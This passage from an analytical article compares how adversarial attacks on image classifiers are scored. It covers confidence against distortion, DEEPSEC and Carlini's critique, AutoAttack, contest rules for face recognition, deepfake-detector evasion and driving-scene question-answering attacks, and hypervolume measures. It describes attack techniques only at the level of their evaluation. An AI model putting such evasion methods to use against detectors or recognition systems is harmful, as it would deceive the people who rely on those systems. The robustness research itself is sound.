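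The high average comes from leaving out the other 866 images. If each failure counted as zero, the average would be 10.3%, and an attack with an average confidence of only 39.3% would beat LLC if it succeeded on more than about 26% of the images. Zero may be too low for a failure, since the classifier can give the target class some probability even when the attack fails. But a class that does not come first has a probability of at most 50%, so the average over all 1,000 images cannot be higher than about 54%.

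The distortion figures have the same problem, because the 134 images on which LLC succeeded are probably easier to attack than the rest. To compare two attacks fairly, a researcher could use only the images on which both succeed, or give failures a fixed penalty. At the least, the researcher needs to report the success rate alongside the two averages.

Even without the selection effect, confidence would be hard to compare across attacks because they stop for different reasons. DeepFool stops at the decision boundary, the Carlini and Wagner attack stops at a margin the user sets, and BIM stops when it runs out of steps. Their confidence figures therefore reflect these stopping rules as much as how well the attacks search.

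### A similar scorecard for ImageNet

*Cross-Layer Strategic Ensemble Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also reports both confidence and distance, but for larger photographs. The researchers attacked MobileNet, a compact classifier, using the first 100 ImageNet validation images that it labelled correctly. They counted success rate and confidence in an attack's favour, and distance and computing time against it. Their main distance measure is the root-mean-square deviation between the original and adversarial images, which is the square root of MSE. They also report a "perception distance", meant to follow human vision more closely.

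Each targeted attack aimed either at the most likely wrong class or at the least likely one. The results for the most likely wrong class, where all four of these attacks succeeded on every image, avoid the selection effect:

| Attack | Confidence in the wrong class | Root-mean-square deviation | Perception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted BIM | 99.99% | 1.175 | 485.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity version | 98.5% | 0.957 | 217.9 |
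| Carlini and Wagner, L2 version | 90.7% | 0.836 | 120.5 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 version | 97.0% | 2.189 | 59.5 |

By root-mean-square deviation, the first three attacks form the Pareto front, and the L-infinity version dominates the L0 version, which changes a few pixels by large amounts. By perception distance, the L0 version is the stealthiest of the four and dominates the L2 version. The L0 version therefore looks like the worst compromise or one of the best, depending on the distance used. Wei and colleagues did not test with viewers which distance is more accurate.

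The selection effect returns when attacks target the least likely class. Targeted BIM's average confidence of 72.6% covers only the 53% of images on which it succeeded. Another attack made the classifier mislabel 91% of the images but never as the least likely class, so its confidence is listed as "N/A".

As with DEEPSEC, the distance column does not fit its definition. BIM could change a pixel value by at most 0.004, or about one step out of 255, so its root-mean-square deviation could not exceed about 1.02 on either pixel scale, yet the untargeted version is listed at 1.186. The column may instead hold the square root of the L2 distance. For FGSM, which changed every pixel value by 0.0078, this would be about 1.74 on a 224 by 224 image, close to the listed 1.735. If so, the ranking by distance is still correct, but the gaps are larger than they look. The MSE of targeted BIM would be about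 four times that of the L2 version, instead of twice.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018), used entropy where the scorecard uses confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability, and 0.72 bits when two classes share it 80 to 20. Low entropy means the classifier is confident, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is confident in the right class, so entropy also needs to be reported with a success rate.

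### Carlini's critique

Nicholas Carlini, whose own attack was among the sixteen, examined four of the platform's attacks and one of its defences in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019). He reported at least one significant flaw in each. Several of his objections affect the comparison of attacks by confidence and distortion, while others concern only the tests of defences.

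**Faulty implementations** affect everything the code produced. On MNIST, with an L-infinity cap of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported a success rate of 30.4% for FGSM, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels, reached 76% in DEEPSEC but 95% with the standard code. BIM and PGD reached 75.6% and 82.4%, where earlier work had reported 100%. Carlini checked these attacks on MNIST, so the size of any error on CIFAR-10 is unknown. The calculation above shows that the FGSM distances on CIFAR-10 are the right size, so any error there would have to be in the direction of the changes. A weak implementation changes both the examples and the set of images that count as successes, so it is hard to tell which way it would bias the average confidence.

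In an early draft of the critique, Carlini also listed settings that differed between the paper and the code. One of them may help explain why L-BFGS beat the Carlini and Wagner attack at κ = 0. DEEPSEC's version used 5 search steps per image to find the weight c, while the original code used 10. Carlini thought this often made little difference to the success rate, but a coarser search for c can leave the perturbation larger than necessary.

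The budgets are a particular problem for the FGSM results. Steps of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 are about three and six times the usual cap of 8/255, or 0.031. Carlini points out that a cap is meant to keep the true label the same, and he notes in the draft that people often struggle to classify CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.1. An example that a person can no longer recognize is not really adversarial, however confident the classifier is. Elsewhere in the study the cap goes up to 0.6, though a cap of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey.

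DEEPSEC reports no error bars, so small differences between attacks are hard to interpret. Carlini ran its FGSM code on MNIST 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much variation, two attacks run once each would need success rates about 19 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. Carlini did not measure how much the confidence or distortion figures varied.

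**The choice of distance** puts some attacks at a disadvantage. Each attack is designed to keep one distance small, but DEEPSEC reports every distance for every attack. FGSM limits only L-infinity distance, so it moves nearly every pixel value by the full step. Its average L2 distance of 5.423 is 98% of the largest that its L-infinity cap allows. For a reader who cares about MSE itself, a high MSE is still a drawback of FGSM, even though the attack wasn't designed to avoid it.

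In the draft, Carlini also argues that attacks without a cap on distortion, such as L-BFGS, Carlini and Wagner's and EAD, should always succeed given enough distortion, if only by turning the image into a picture of something else. He therefore considers their success rate meaningless and would score them on the distortion they need.

Carlini's other main objections concern the defences. Ling and colleagues made adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, which measures transfer rather than resistance to direct attack. They averaged results over attacks, although a real attacker would use the most effective one. They also trained the PGD-based defence on a mix of clean and adversarial images, used too small a model, and made 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Carlini advised readers to disregard the three tables of defence results except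 as evidence about transfer. This advice does not cover the table of attack scores.

The selection effect appears in the defence results too. Ling and colleagues tested the defences only on examples that had fooled the undefended model, which numbered 134 for LLC and all 1,000 for its iterative version, ILLC. Against the PGD-trained model, LLC succeeded on 39% of its examples and ILLC on 16.3%. LLC therefore had the higher success rate but fooled the defended model on fewer images, about 52 compared with 163.

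### The practice that prevailed

Researchers who test the robustness of image classifiers now mostly fix a distortion budget and attack every test image within it. They report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right, instead of average confidence. The standard tool is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack.

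This is the first of the four ways to combine two measures. It caps distortion and uses success rate as the score. It solves the problem with LLC by keeping failures in the denominator. It also replaces the average over attacks with the worst case for each image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 6 out of ten and another fools images 4 to 9. Each attack succeeds 60% of the time, so their average is also 60%, but an attacker who can use both fools nine of the ten.

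*Adversarial Frontiers* lists the usual reference budgets. The last two columns show how much MSE they allow, assuming 224 by 224 images for ImageNet:

| Images | Budget | Largest possible MSE (pixels from 0 to 255) | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity distance of 8/255 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 distance of 0.5 | 5.3 | 40.9 dB |
| ImageNet | L-infinity distance of 4/255 | 16 | 36.1 dB |
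| ImageNet | L2 distance of 3.0 | 3.9 | 42.2 dB |

An L2 budget is a cap on MSE. On average, DEEPSEC's Carlini and Wagner examples fall well within the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, even at κ = 20, while its FGSM examples exceed it more than tenfold.

Confidence still matters within the attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack as a problem with two objectives, a misclassification loss and the size of the perturbation. Fixed-budget attacks optimize the loss as far as the cap on perturbation size allows, which tends to produce high confidence, while minimum-norm attacks accept lower confidence for a smaller perturbation. But the final score counts only whether the label is wrong.

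The same budgets were still in use in 2026. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones and finds robust accuracies between 27% and 64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At the smaller L2 budget of 0.5, one model reaches 87.28%. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) tests a fast training method at 8/255 and reports a robust accuracy of 50.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs. The method beats the best earlier fast method by 0.46 points, a lead that would be hard to interpret without the error bars Carlini had asked for.

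Ranking attacks at a single budget can still be misleading. *SDM* (2026) introduces a new attack and compares it with older ones at six L-infinity budgets, from 4/255 to 24/255, and six L2 budgets, from 0.5 to 3.0. The new attack has the highest success rate at every budget, but the order of the older attacks changes. On a defended CIFAR-10 model, the Carlini and Wagner attack beats APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, by 32.59% to 31.81% at the smallest L-infinity budget. APGD leads by 57.28% to 56.28% at the next budget and stays ahead at all larger ones. The same reversal occurs with L2 budgets, and at a distance of 3.0, APGD reaches 99.99%, while the Carlini and Wagner attack has levelled off at 94.74%.

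Rankings of defences also depend on the perturbation budget. When *Adversarial Frontiers* varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places when the L-infinity budget changed.

Cinà and colleagues avoid choosing a budget by using the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. They take the smallest perturbation that any attack in their collection found for each image, and treat the resulting curve as the best achievable one. An attack's "optimality" is then

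(A − area under the attack's curve) / (A − area under the best curve)

where A is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images times the budget at which the best curve reaches zero. If A is 0.9, the best curve has an area of 0.3 and the attack's curve has an area of 0.4, the optimality is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. This is a score for distortion alone, with misclassification as a requirement, so extra confidence earns nothing.

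The tests covered 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. For L2 distance on CIFAR-10, APGD tied for first at 92.9% with DDN, which handles the direction and length of a perturbation separately. The tests also showed that the trouble with DEEPSEC's code was not unusual. For L1 distance on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, but the version in a widely available library scored about 26% because it made five random starts instead of one and used up its 2,000 passes before it could try smaller perturbations. For L2 distance on ImageNet, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which used a different loss function by default, scored 95.9%.

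## The 2022 face recognition contest: confidence first, stealth as tie-breaker

DEEPSEC and AttackBench score attacks that their inventors designed for other purposes, whereas contest participants know the scoring rule in advance and can build their attacks around it. The face recognition track of the 2022 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC 2022) ranked altered photographs by confidence and used stealth only to break ties. It opened on 12 August at the hacker convention Def Con and ran until 23 September, according to Biometric Update's *Def Con contest pits hackers against facial recognition systems*.

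### The rules

Adversa AI, an AI security company, prepared the track and explained the rules in *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition*. Contestants received photographs of ten people and online access to a model that recognized them. They had to alter each photograph so that the model took it for each of the other nine people, which makes 90 source-target pairs. Each altered photograph received two scores between 0 and 1:

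- Confidence is the probability that the model gave the target identity. This was the main score.
- Stealthiness is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the altered photograph and the original. This was the tie-breaker.

The contest therefore used structural similarity (SSIM) where many other comparisons use MSE. SSIM cannot be converted into MSE, so the published scores do not show who would have won if the contest had measured stealth with MSE.

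An attack counted as a success only if the model recognized the target and stealthiness was at least 0.5. Successful attacks were then scored on confidence. The security company CUJO AI, a co-organizer, describes the scoring slightly differently in *MLSEC 2022* (2022), saying that only confidence counted toward the scoreboard and stealthiness was informational. The published results rank in the same order under both versions because there are no ties.

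### Five results ranked three ways

*MLSec 2022* (2022), Adversa AI's review of the contest, gives both totals for the five contestants who finished first to fourth and sixth. The maximum for each total is 90. The last two columns show how the five would rank by Pareto dominance and by an equal-weight sum.

| Place | Contestant | Confidence | Stealthiness | On the Pareto front? | Sum (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
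| 1 | Alexander Meinke | 89.999912 | 54.27 | Yes | 144.27 (3) |
| 2 | Zhe Zhao and team | 89.999494 | 48.72 | No | 138.72 (5) |
| 3 | Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | 89.998329 | 57.69 | Yes | 147.68 (2) |
| 4 | Jérôme Rony | 89.984533 | 61.05 | Yes | 151.04 (1) |
| 6 | Ryan Reeves | 89.029803 | 52.79 | No | 141.82 (4) |

Meinke dominates Zhao, with higher totals on both measures, so no weighting of the two could justify Zhao's second place. Meinke, Bunzel and Graner, and Rony all dominate Reeves. Rony is on the Pareto front because he has the best stealthiness score of the five. Ranking by the sum of the two measures puts Rony first and moves Zhao from second place to last.

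Meinke's average confidence was only 0.017 percentage points higher than Rony's, while Rony's average similarity was 7.5 points higher (0.678 against 0.603). But the official ranking put Meinke three places ahead. A weighted sum would put Meinke first only if a point of confidence counted at least about 2,160 times as much as a point of stealthiness. Rony would win if it counted less than 244 times as much, and Bunzel and Graner would win in between.

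The tie-breaker hardly mattered because the organizers kept the totals to six decimal places. Even the two closest totals, Meinke's and Zhao's, differ by 0.000418. Coarser rounding would have changed the winner. If average confidence were rounded to a hundredth of a percentage point, the top three would tie at 100.00% and Bunzel and Graner would win on stealthiness. If it were rounded to a tenth of a point, Rony would join the tie and win.

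The totals also show that the top four fooled the model on all 90 pairs. Rony's confidence total falls short of 90 by 0.0155. Even if one photograph accounted for the whole shortfall, its confidence would be 98.5%. The main score therefore separated these four by tiny differences near the top of the softmax scale, where confidence is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

### How contestants responded to the rule

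Meinke blended part of the target's photograph into the original and then refined the result with an existing search method. The refinement took several hours and raised his total by 0.0005%, or about 0.00045 points. His lead over Zhao was roughly that size, so the refinement may have decided first place. In his write-up, he asked whether it was worth the time and answered "Absolutely!" He still considered stealth, looking for a change large enough to raise confidence without reducing stealthiness too much.

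Bunzel and Graner also pasted the target's face into the source photograph and adjusted its position, size, rotation and transparency. According to Adversa AI, they needed as few as 7.7 requests to the model per successful attack, but used about 200 per attack to reach their final score. So most of their requests went into improving attacks that could already succeed.

The organizers did not limit requests or count them in the results, so this kind of refinement carried no penalty. CUJO AI recorded 891,640 requests to the face recognition service and notes that the winner sent the most.

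Zhao's team developed its attack mainly on its own substitute models and sent the second-fewest requests. Its average stealthiness was 0.541, close to the minimum of 0.5. Under the contest's rules, contestants had no reason to aim for a higher stealthiness score unless a tie seemed likely.

Rony, a co-author of AttackBench, also worked on a substitute model and sent only a few hundred requests. He treated confidence as a requirement the attack had to meet, and when he later tried to raise his confidence total, he found he would have to redesign the algorithm. Adversa AI gave him an honourable mention and called stealthiness a key characteristic of successful real-world attacks, although it had ranked the stealthiest of these entries fourth under its own rule.

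Reeves used a face-swapping program and chose source pictures that gave high confidence. He found that changing an image's dimensions could raise its confidence from about 0.50 to 0.99 or more. Because resizing can change the score this much, the score may be a poor measure of how well an attack would work outside the contest.

The new rankings use the images that contestants submitted under the original rule, and the contestants would probably have submitted different ones under another rule. Zhao's team, for example, might have given up a little confidence for much better similarity. CUJO AI credits Meinke with the idea that a future contest could make more use of the stealthiness score, and suggests it too.

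### Contests that fixed one measure and scored the other

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes Google Brain's contest at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference. The organizers divided 5,000 images into batches of 100 and randomly gave each batch an L-infinity cap of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 on the change to any pixel value. Their software clipped any larger change to the cap. An attack earned one point each time an image fooled a competing defence, and attackers could not query the defences beforehand.

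Attacks earned no extra points for confidence or for keeping perturbations below the cap, so attackers had good reason to perturb images right up to it. The team TSAIL won both attack tracks. In the untargeted track, its attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the cap, so a pixel value that moved in the same direction every time ended exactly at the cap. It fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, just ahead of the team Sangxia with 77.7%. Against the defence that resisted each attack best, however, TSAIL's success rate was 13.6% and Sangxia's was 34.1%, so scoring attacks by their worst case would have put Sangxia ahead of TSAIL.

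The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, held at the same conference under its new name, NeurIPS, did the opposite by requiring misclassification and scoring the size of the perturbation. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) that attackers could send a model up to 1,000 queries per image but saw only the predicted label. They therefore could not have maximized confidence directly even if it had counted. An attack's score was its median L2 distance over all test images and the five most robust models, and lower scores were better. According to *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-place entry in the targeted track, the final round used 200 images, so each median covered 1,000 distances.

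If an attack failed on an image, the organizers counted a uniform grey picture as its result. This avoids the problem in DEEPSEC, where an attack could look good by succeeding only on easy images. But a median ignores how bad the worse half of the results are. An attack that achieved a distance of 1 in 51% of cases and failed in the rest would beat one that always succeeded with a distance of 1.1. One advantage of the median is that it ranks attacks the same way for L2 distance and MSE, apart from small effects when it averages two middle values, while the mean L2 distance and mean MSE can rank them differently.

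A rule of this kind would have put Rony first and Zhao fourth in 2022, because the top four all fooled the model on every pair and would have been ranked by stealthiness alone.

### Contests that score both

Some contests multiply stealth by effectiveness. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, a 2021 contest for attacks with no cap on the perturbation. In the first two rounds, the score was the success rate multiplied by two image-quality scores. One measured how natural the altered images were as a set. The other came from learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), a distance between two images computed from a neural network's internal features. In the final round, people rated the successful images.

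The winning team, AdvRandom, used a momentum-based attack like TSAIL's, but raised the L-infinity cap in stages, from 4 steps to at most 64, so not every image received the largest perturbation. It stopped once a separate set of models gave the true class a probability below 1%. Because the score included image quality, a perturbation larger than necessary reduced the score, unlike in 2017.

The team GoodAdv had the lowest success rate of the final top five in both automated rounds, yet came second after the human ratings. The organizers credit the visual quality of its images. AdvRandom's figures give the runner-up an average quality score of 2.3 out of 5, which would mean that its images fooled the final models about 92% of the time. That success rate may be another reason for its rank.

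A more recent contest, AADD-2025, asked teams to alter AI-generated images so that detectors would accept them as real. The winning team's paper, *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), gives the score as

score = Σ over detectors, Σ over images, SSIM × [1 if the detector answers "real", otherwise 0]

The formula multiplies the two measures, although the organizers, from the University of Catania's IPLAB, call it a weighted average. A failed attack scores zero however well it hides, and extra confidence does not raise the score once the detector has given the wrong answer.

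A similar rule for the 2022 contest would multiply confidence by similarity for each of the 90 pairs and add up the products. The top four had confidence so close to 1 that their totals would be within 0.016 of their stealthiness totals. Reeves's total would be between 51.8 and 52.8. The order would be Rony, Bunzel and Graner, Meinke, Reeves, Zhao, the same as for the equal-weight sum.

Bunzel and Graner competed again in 2025, and their team came third. *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* (2025), by Göller, Graner and colleagues, describes their approach. The contest used four detectors, two of which the organizers kept hidden. Perturbations meant to transfer to the hidden detectors had to be stronger, which lowered SSIM. The team therefore kept perturbations small on low-resolution images (average SSIM 0.997) and allowed stronger ones on high-resolution images (average 0.869). The team's images fooled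 the two known detectors about 98% of the time but the hidden ones less than 4% of the time. The hidden detectors added only 90 points to the team's final score of 2,679.

Under this formula, fooling one more detector can make up for a considerable loss of similarity. An image that fools two detectors with an SSIM of 0.99 earns 1.98 points, while one that fools three with an SSIM of 0.70 earns 2.10. Battiato, Casu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* that SSIM among the top three teams ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and the third-placed team had the 0.93. To beat that team's score, the team with an SSIM of 0.74 needed roughly 3,600 successes, compared with the third-placed team's 2,857, which suggests that it gave up similarity to fool more detectors. The top three scores were within 61 points of each other.

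The 2026 edition added LPIPS to the score and compressed the submitted images before testing them, to imitate what happens on social media. The scores were much further apart. The final leaderboard in IPLAB's *AADD-2026* lists the winner at 5,561.78, the second team at 4,725.74 and the third at 2,845.52.

Another 2026 contest also multiplied its measures together, this time to score attacks on models that answer questions about driving scenes. Teams could alter the six camera images of each scene and add text to the end of the questions. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the score for each answer as its degree of error, from 0 to 100, multiplied by the average image similarity and by 0.99 for every added character. At that rate, 69 added characters halve the score, so several leading teams left the questions unchanged and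 focused on the images.

The winning team, MR-CAS, added scattered characters and local blur to the images, and the fifth-placed team wrote short phrases across all six views. A viewer would probably notice such writing. But the contest measured similarity by comparing numerical representations of the images, and MR-CAS's final score of 76.63 required an average similarity of at least 0.766.

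## Pareto fronts and hypervolume: scoring the whole trade-off

A contest entry is one compromise between stealth and effectiveness, but most attacks can produce many. The Carlini and Wagner attack, for example, gives a different image for every value of κ. Some attacks search for a range of compromises in a single run, and some scores rate the whole range at once.

### Evolutionary attacks

An evolutionary attack improves a population of candidate perturbations over many generations. In each generation, it makes new candidates by combining old ones and changing some values at random. It then adds each new candidate to the image, gets the classifier's probabilities for the result, and keeps the best candidates. Since the attack needs only the classifier's outputs, it works on models whose gradients the attacker can't see.

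With two objectives, the best candidates are those that no other candidate dominates. A common procedure fills the next generation with successive Pareto fronts. If only part of a front fits, it first selects the candidates with fewer close neighbours, which keeps the population spread out. Ideally, the final population ranges from almost unaltered images to heavily altered ones that fool the classifier completely.

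Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono (2020), in *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*, presented what they described as the first attack of this kind. Its basic version minimizes the probability of the true class and the size of the perturbation. It uses an algorithm called MOEA/D, which searches with many different pairs of weights at once. For each pair, a candidate's score is the larger of two weighted shortfalls:

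score = max(w₁ × |f₁ − best f₁|, w₂ × |f₂ − best f₂|)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two objectives, and a lower score is better. This rule can find compromises that a weighted sum misses, as in the earlier example of three invented attacks with MSEs of 4, 20 and 60 and confidences of 60%, 65% and 99%. The best values are an MSE of 4 and a confidence of 99%. The shortfalls from these are 0 and 39 for the first attack, 16 and 34 for the second, and 56 and 0 for the third. With equal weights, the scores are the larger shortfalls, 39, 34 and 56, so the second attack has the best score.

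Suzuki and his co-authors tested the basic version on ImageNet photographs with the VGG16 classifier. They measured perturbations by root-mean-square error, which ranks images in the same order as MSE. For a picture of an airliner, the attack cut the probability of "airliner" from 99.7% to 3.0% and raised "aircraft carrier" to 94.9%. For the other four photographs, the leading wrong label reached only 18% to 31%. An attack that only lowers the true class's probability, as NewtonFool does, may leave the classifier without high confidence in any other class.

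The same search works with other objectives. On a CIFAR-10 picture of a frog, Suzuki and colleagues minimized the number of changed pixels and the sum of the changes, and found successful images with 15 to over 400 changed pixels. In another run, they minimized the size of the perturbation and the average and spread of the true class's probability as the picture rotated. For one of the resulting images, the probability of "frog" stayed below 6% at nine angles from −60 to 60 degrees.

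Searching for an adversarial image is harder with large photographs because they have so many pixel values. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) presents LMOA, an attack that changes only part of the picture. It uses a separate network to estimate which part the classifier relies on, then searches for changes to that part that minimize both the true class's probability and the L2 distance. The search uses a population of 50 over 200 generations, which takes 10,000 queries per image.

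On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, LMOA reduced the accuracy of two classifiers, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3, from over 77% to zero. When Suzuki and colleagues' attack was tested on 30 images, ResNet-101 still classified two correctly and Inception-v3 five, and the attack covered the pictures in visible noise. LMOA's advantage over the five other attacks in the study is less clear. If all the published distances use the same pixel scale, LMOA dominates two of them on ResNet-101 and one on Inception-v3. On each classifier, the remaining attacks left more images correctly classified than LMOA did but changed the pictures less.

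LMOA also needs a rule for choosing one image from each front. Wang, Yin and colleagues chose the successful image with the smallest total pixel change, so the other images on the front did not affect their results.

*MoCo-EA* (2026) describes an evolutionary attack that works without using two objectives. It caps the size of the perturbation and ranks successful candidates above unsuccessful ones. Within each group, it ranks candidates higher when the classifier is less confident in the true label. The size of a perturbation doesn't affect its rank as long as it stays within the cap.

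### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, used the front to score classifiers instead of attacks. They start from how far the true class is ahead of the others. For an image x with true class y, this lead is

L(δ) = max(0, p_y(x + δ) − highest probability among the other classes)

The lead is calculated from probabilities, so it stays between 0 and 1. It is zero whenever the classifier gets the image wrong, however confident the classifier is in the wrong class.

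The "adversarial frontier" gives the smallest lead that an attacker can reach at each L2 distance z:

F(z) = smallest L(δ) over all perturbations with ‖δ‖ = z

The adversarial hypervolume is the area under this frontier up to a maximum distance ε, or ∫ F(z) dz from 0 to ε. A higher value means a more robust classifier. In general, hypervolume is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to each point on a front. Here the reference point is (0, 0), which means no perturbation and no lead.

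Nobody can compute F exactly, so Guo and her or his co-authors estimate it at N evenly spaced distances by running a strong attack at each one. If distances are rescaled so that ε equals 1, the area is

hypervolume = (F(ε/N) + F(2ε/N) + … + F(ε)) / N

The hypervolume is the average lead over the N distances. If the leads after an attack at five distances are 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0, the hypervolume is 0.34. The sum slightly underestimates the true area, by at most ε²L₀/N before rescaling, where L₀ is the steepest slope of the frontier. In the team's tests, the error became negligible beyond about ten distances.

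For CIFAR-10, they used ten distances up to 0.5 and a version of APGD that attacks the lead directly. The table shows five of their ten classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy at L2 distance 0.5 | Adversarial hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, best defended version | 95.16% | 83.84% | 0.614 |
| WideResNet-70-16, defended | 92.41% | 80.56% | 0.617 |
| ResNet-18, helper-based adversarial training | 90.57% | 76.34% | 0.589 |
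| ResNet-18, the team's own training method | 93.50% | 76.28% | 0.725 |
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 94.78% | 0.35% | 0.169 |

Accuracy at 0.5 and hypervolume rank the nine defended classifiers in almost unrelated orders, with a rank correlation of only 0.08. Guo, Gong and colleagues' own ResNet-18 ranks seventh by accuracy but first by hypervolume, while the most accurate classifier drops to fifth. The team describes the two measures as generally consistent, and both do rank the undefended network last.

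Much of the difference comes from how confident the classifiers are. The accuracy at each of the ten distances must lie between the two accuracies in the table. Dividing the hypervolume by these bounds shows that the most accurate classifier has an average lead of at most 0.73 on the images it still gets right, while the team's ResNet-18 has an average lead of at least 0.77. Higher confidence in correct answers therefore raises a classifier's hypervolume. Doubling all of a classifier's logits, for example, would raise its hypervolume without changing any predicted label.

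The team saw a similar effect when they removed computer-generated images from their training data. Accuracy at 0.5 fell from 76.28% to 63.74%, but hypervolume rose slightly, from 0.725 to 0.729. They suggested that the classifier had become overconfident and concluded that hypervolume should accompany accuracy rather than replace it.

### Squaring the distance can change the winner

Hypervolume can score attacks too, with a reference point at the worst outcome. Suppose that the reference point is an L2 distance of 1 and a confidence of 0. Attack A offers two compromises and attack B only one:

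| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance and confidence | (0.10, 0.5) and (0.40, 1.0) | (0.26, 1.0) |
| Area | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Squared distance and confidence | (0.01, 0.5) and (0.16, 1.0) | (0.0676, 1.0) |
| Area | 0.915 | 0.932 |

By L2 distance, A's fainter image covers a rectangle 0.90 wide and 0.5 high, an area of 0.45. Its stronger image adds a rectangle 0.60 wide and 0.5 high above that, which brings the total to 0.75. B covers 0.74 × 1.0 = 0.74, so A scores higher. With squared distances, the same images give A an area of 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.915 and B an area of 0.932, which reverses the ranking.

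Squaring the distances changes the order because the area depends on the average distance needed over all confidence levels. A needs 0.10 for the lower half of the confidence scale and 0.40 for the upper half, an average of 0.25, just below B's 0.26. Squaring gives A's 0.40 much more weight, so B wins. B also wins by MSE, because dividing the squared distances by the number of pixel values shrinks both areas by the same factor.

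Pareto dominance is the same on either scale, because if one distance is smaller than another, its square is smaller too, and dominance depends only on such comparisons. B's image still dominates A's stronger one, and neither B's image nor A's fainter one dominates the other. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves more generally that any strictly increasing transformation of the objectives leaves the set of undominated solutions unchanged.

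Area also depends on the size of the gaps. According to *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022), hypervolume implicitly treats a linear change in one objective as equivalent to a linear change in the other. Multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change the winner, as *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) notes, so it doesn't matter whether pixels range from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. This is an advantage over a weighted sum with fixed weights, but it doesn't help with the choice between L2 distance and MSE.

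The choice of reference point can also change the winner. If only confidence above 10% (chance level for ten classes) counted, B would win even with L2 distance, 0.666 to 0.660.

The adversarial hypervolume of Guo, Gong and colleagues has the same weakness. Each of its ten steps carries a tenth of the weight when distance is measured in L2. Squared distance would give the first step 1% of the weight and the last 19%, which would favour classifiers that hold up against larger perturbations.

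### AttackBench and the curve of success

AttackBench's optimality score also rates a whole curve, but the curve tracks success rate instead of confidence. Computing the score requires the size of the smallest perturbation with which an attack succeeds on each image. Attacks designed for a fixed cap on perturbation size don't normally provide this, so Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest cap at which these attacks succeed.

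Attacks with similar success rates can have very different curves. On CIFAR-10, with no limit on L2 distance, the one-step gradient attack fooled the classifiers on 97.6% of images, and DDN, one of the two best attacks, fooled them on all images. But the one-step attack's optimality score was 37.9%, compared with 92.9% for DDN, because it needed much larger perturbations to succeed.

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, because each one missed smaller perturbations that another found. *Adversarial Frontiers* therefore combines attacks and divides a fixed amount of computation among them, adding it wherever it improves the score most per extra pass through the model. With 4,000 passes per image, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of 13 classifiers that were not used to choose it.

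The paper also ranks defences by area. For each image, it finds the defence that withstands the largest perturbation, and combines these best cases into a "defense frontier". A defence's score is the area under its robust accuracy curve divided by the area under this frontier. This gives a ranking even when the curves cross. Two CIFAR-10 defences in the study, for example, swap ranks at L2 distances beyond the usual budget of 0.5.

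Neither area score needs a budget, but both depend on the distance scale. The area under an attack's curve is essentially the average distance it needs. Suppose a classifier gets three images right, and attack A needs L2 distances of 0.10, 0.40 and 1 to fool it, while attack B needs 0.26, 0.26 and 1. AttackBench's formula gives A an optimality of 91.5% and B 90.2%. With squared distances, A scores 95.2% and B 97.0%. So the attack that ranks as stealthier by L2 distance can rank as less stealthy by MSE, even though the two measures rank attacks the same way on any single image.

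### Two objectives or a cap

A search for the whole front explores compromises that the attacker may never use. In a 2026 paper on designing noise patterns that work on many images, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues argue for a cap on MSE instead. A cap rules out every pattern that is too visible, so the search can concentrate on fooling the classifier. They build on a 2024 attack called EUPA, whose inventors tried both approaches and preferred the cap, reasoning that there is little point in making noise fainter once it is faint enough. One sentence of the 2026 paper reverses this result, but the rest of its argument makes clear that this is a slip.

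Their score for a pattern Δ is

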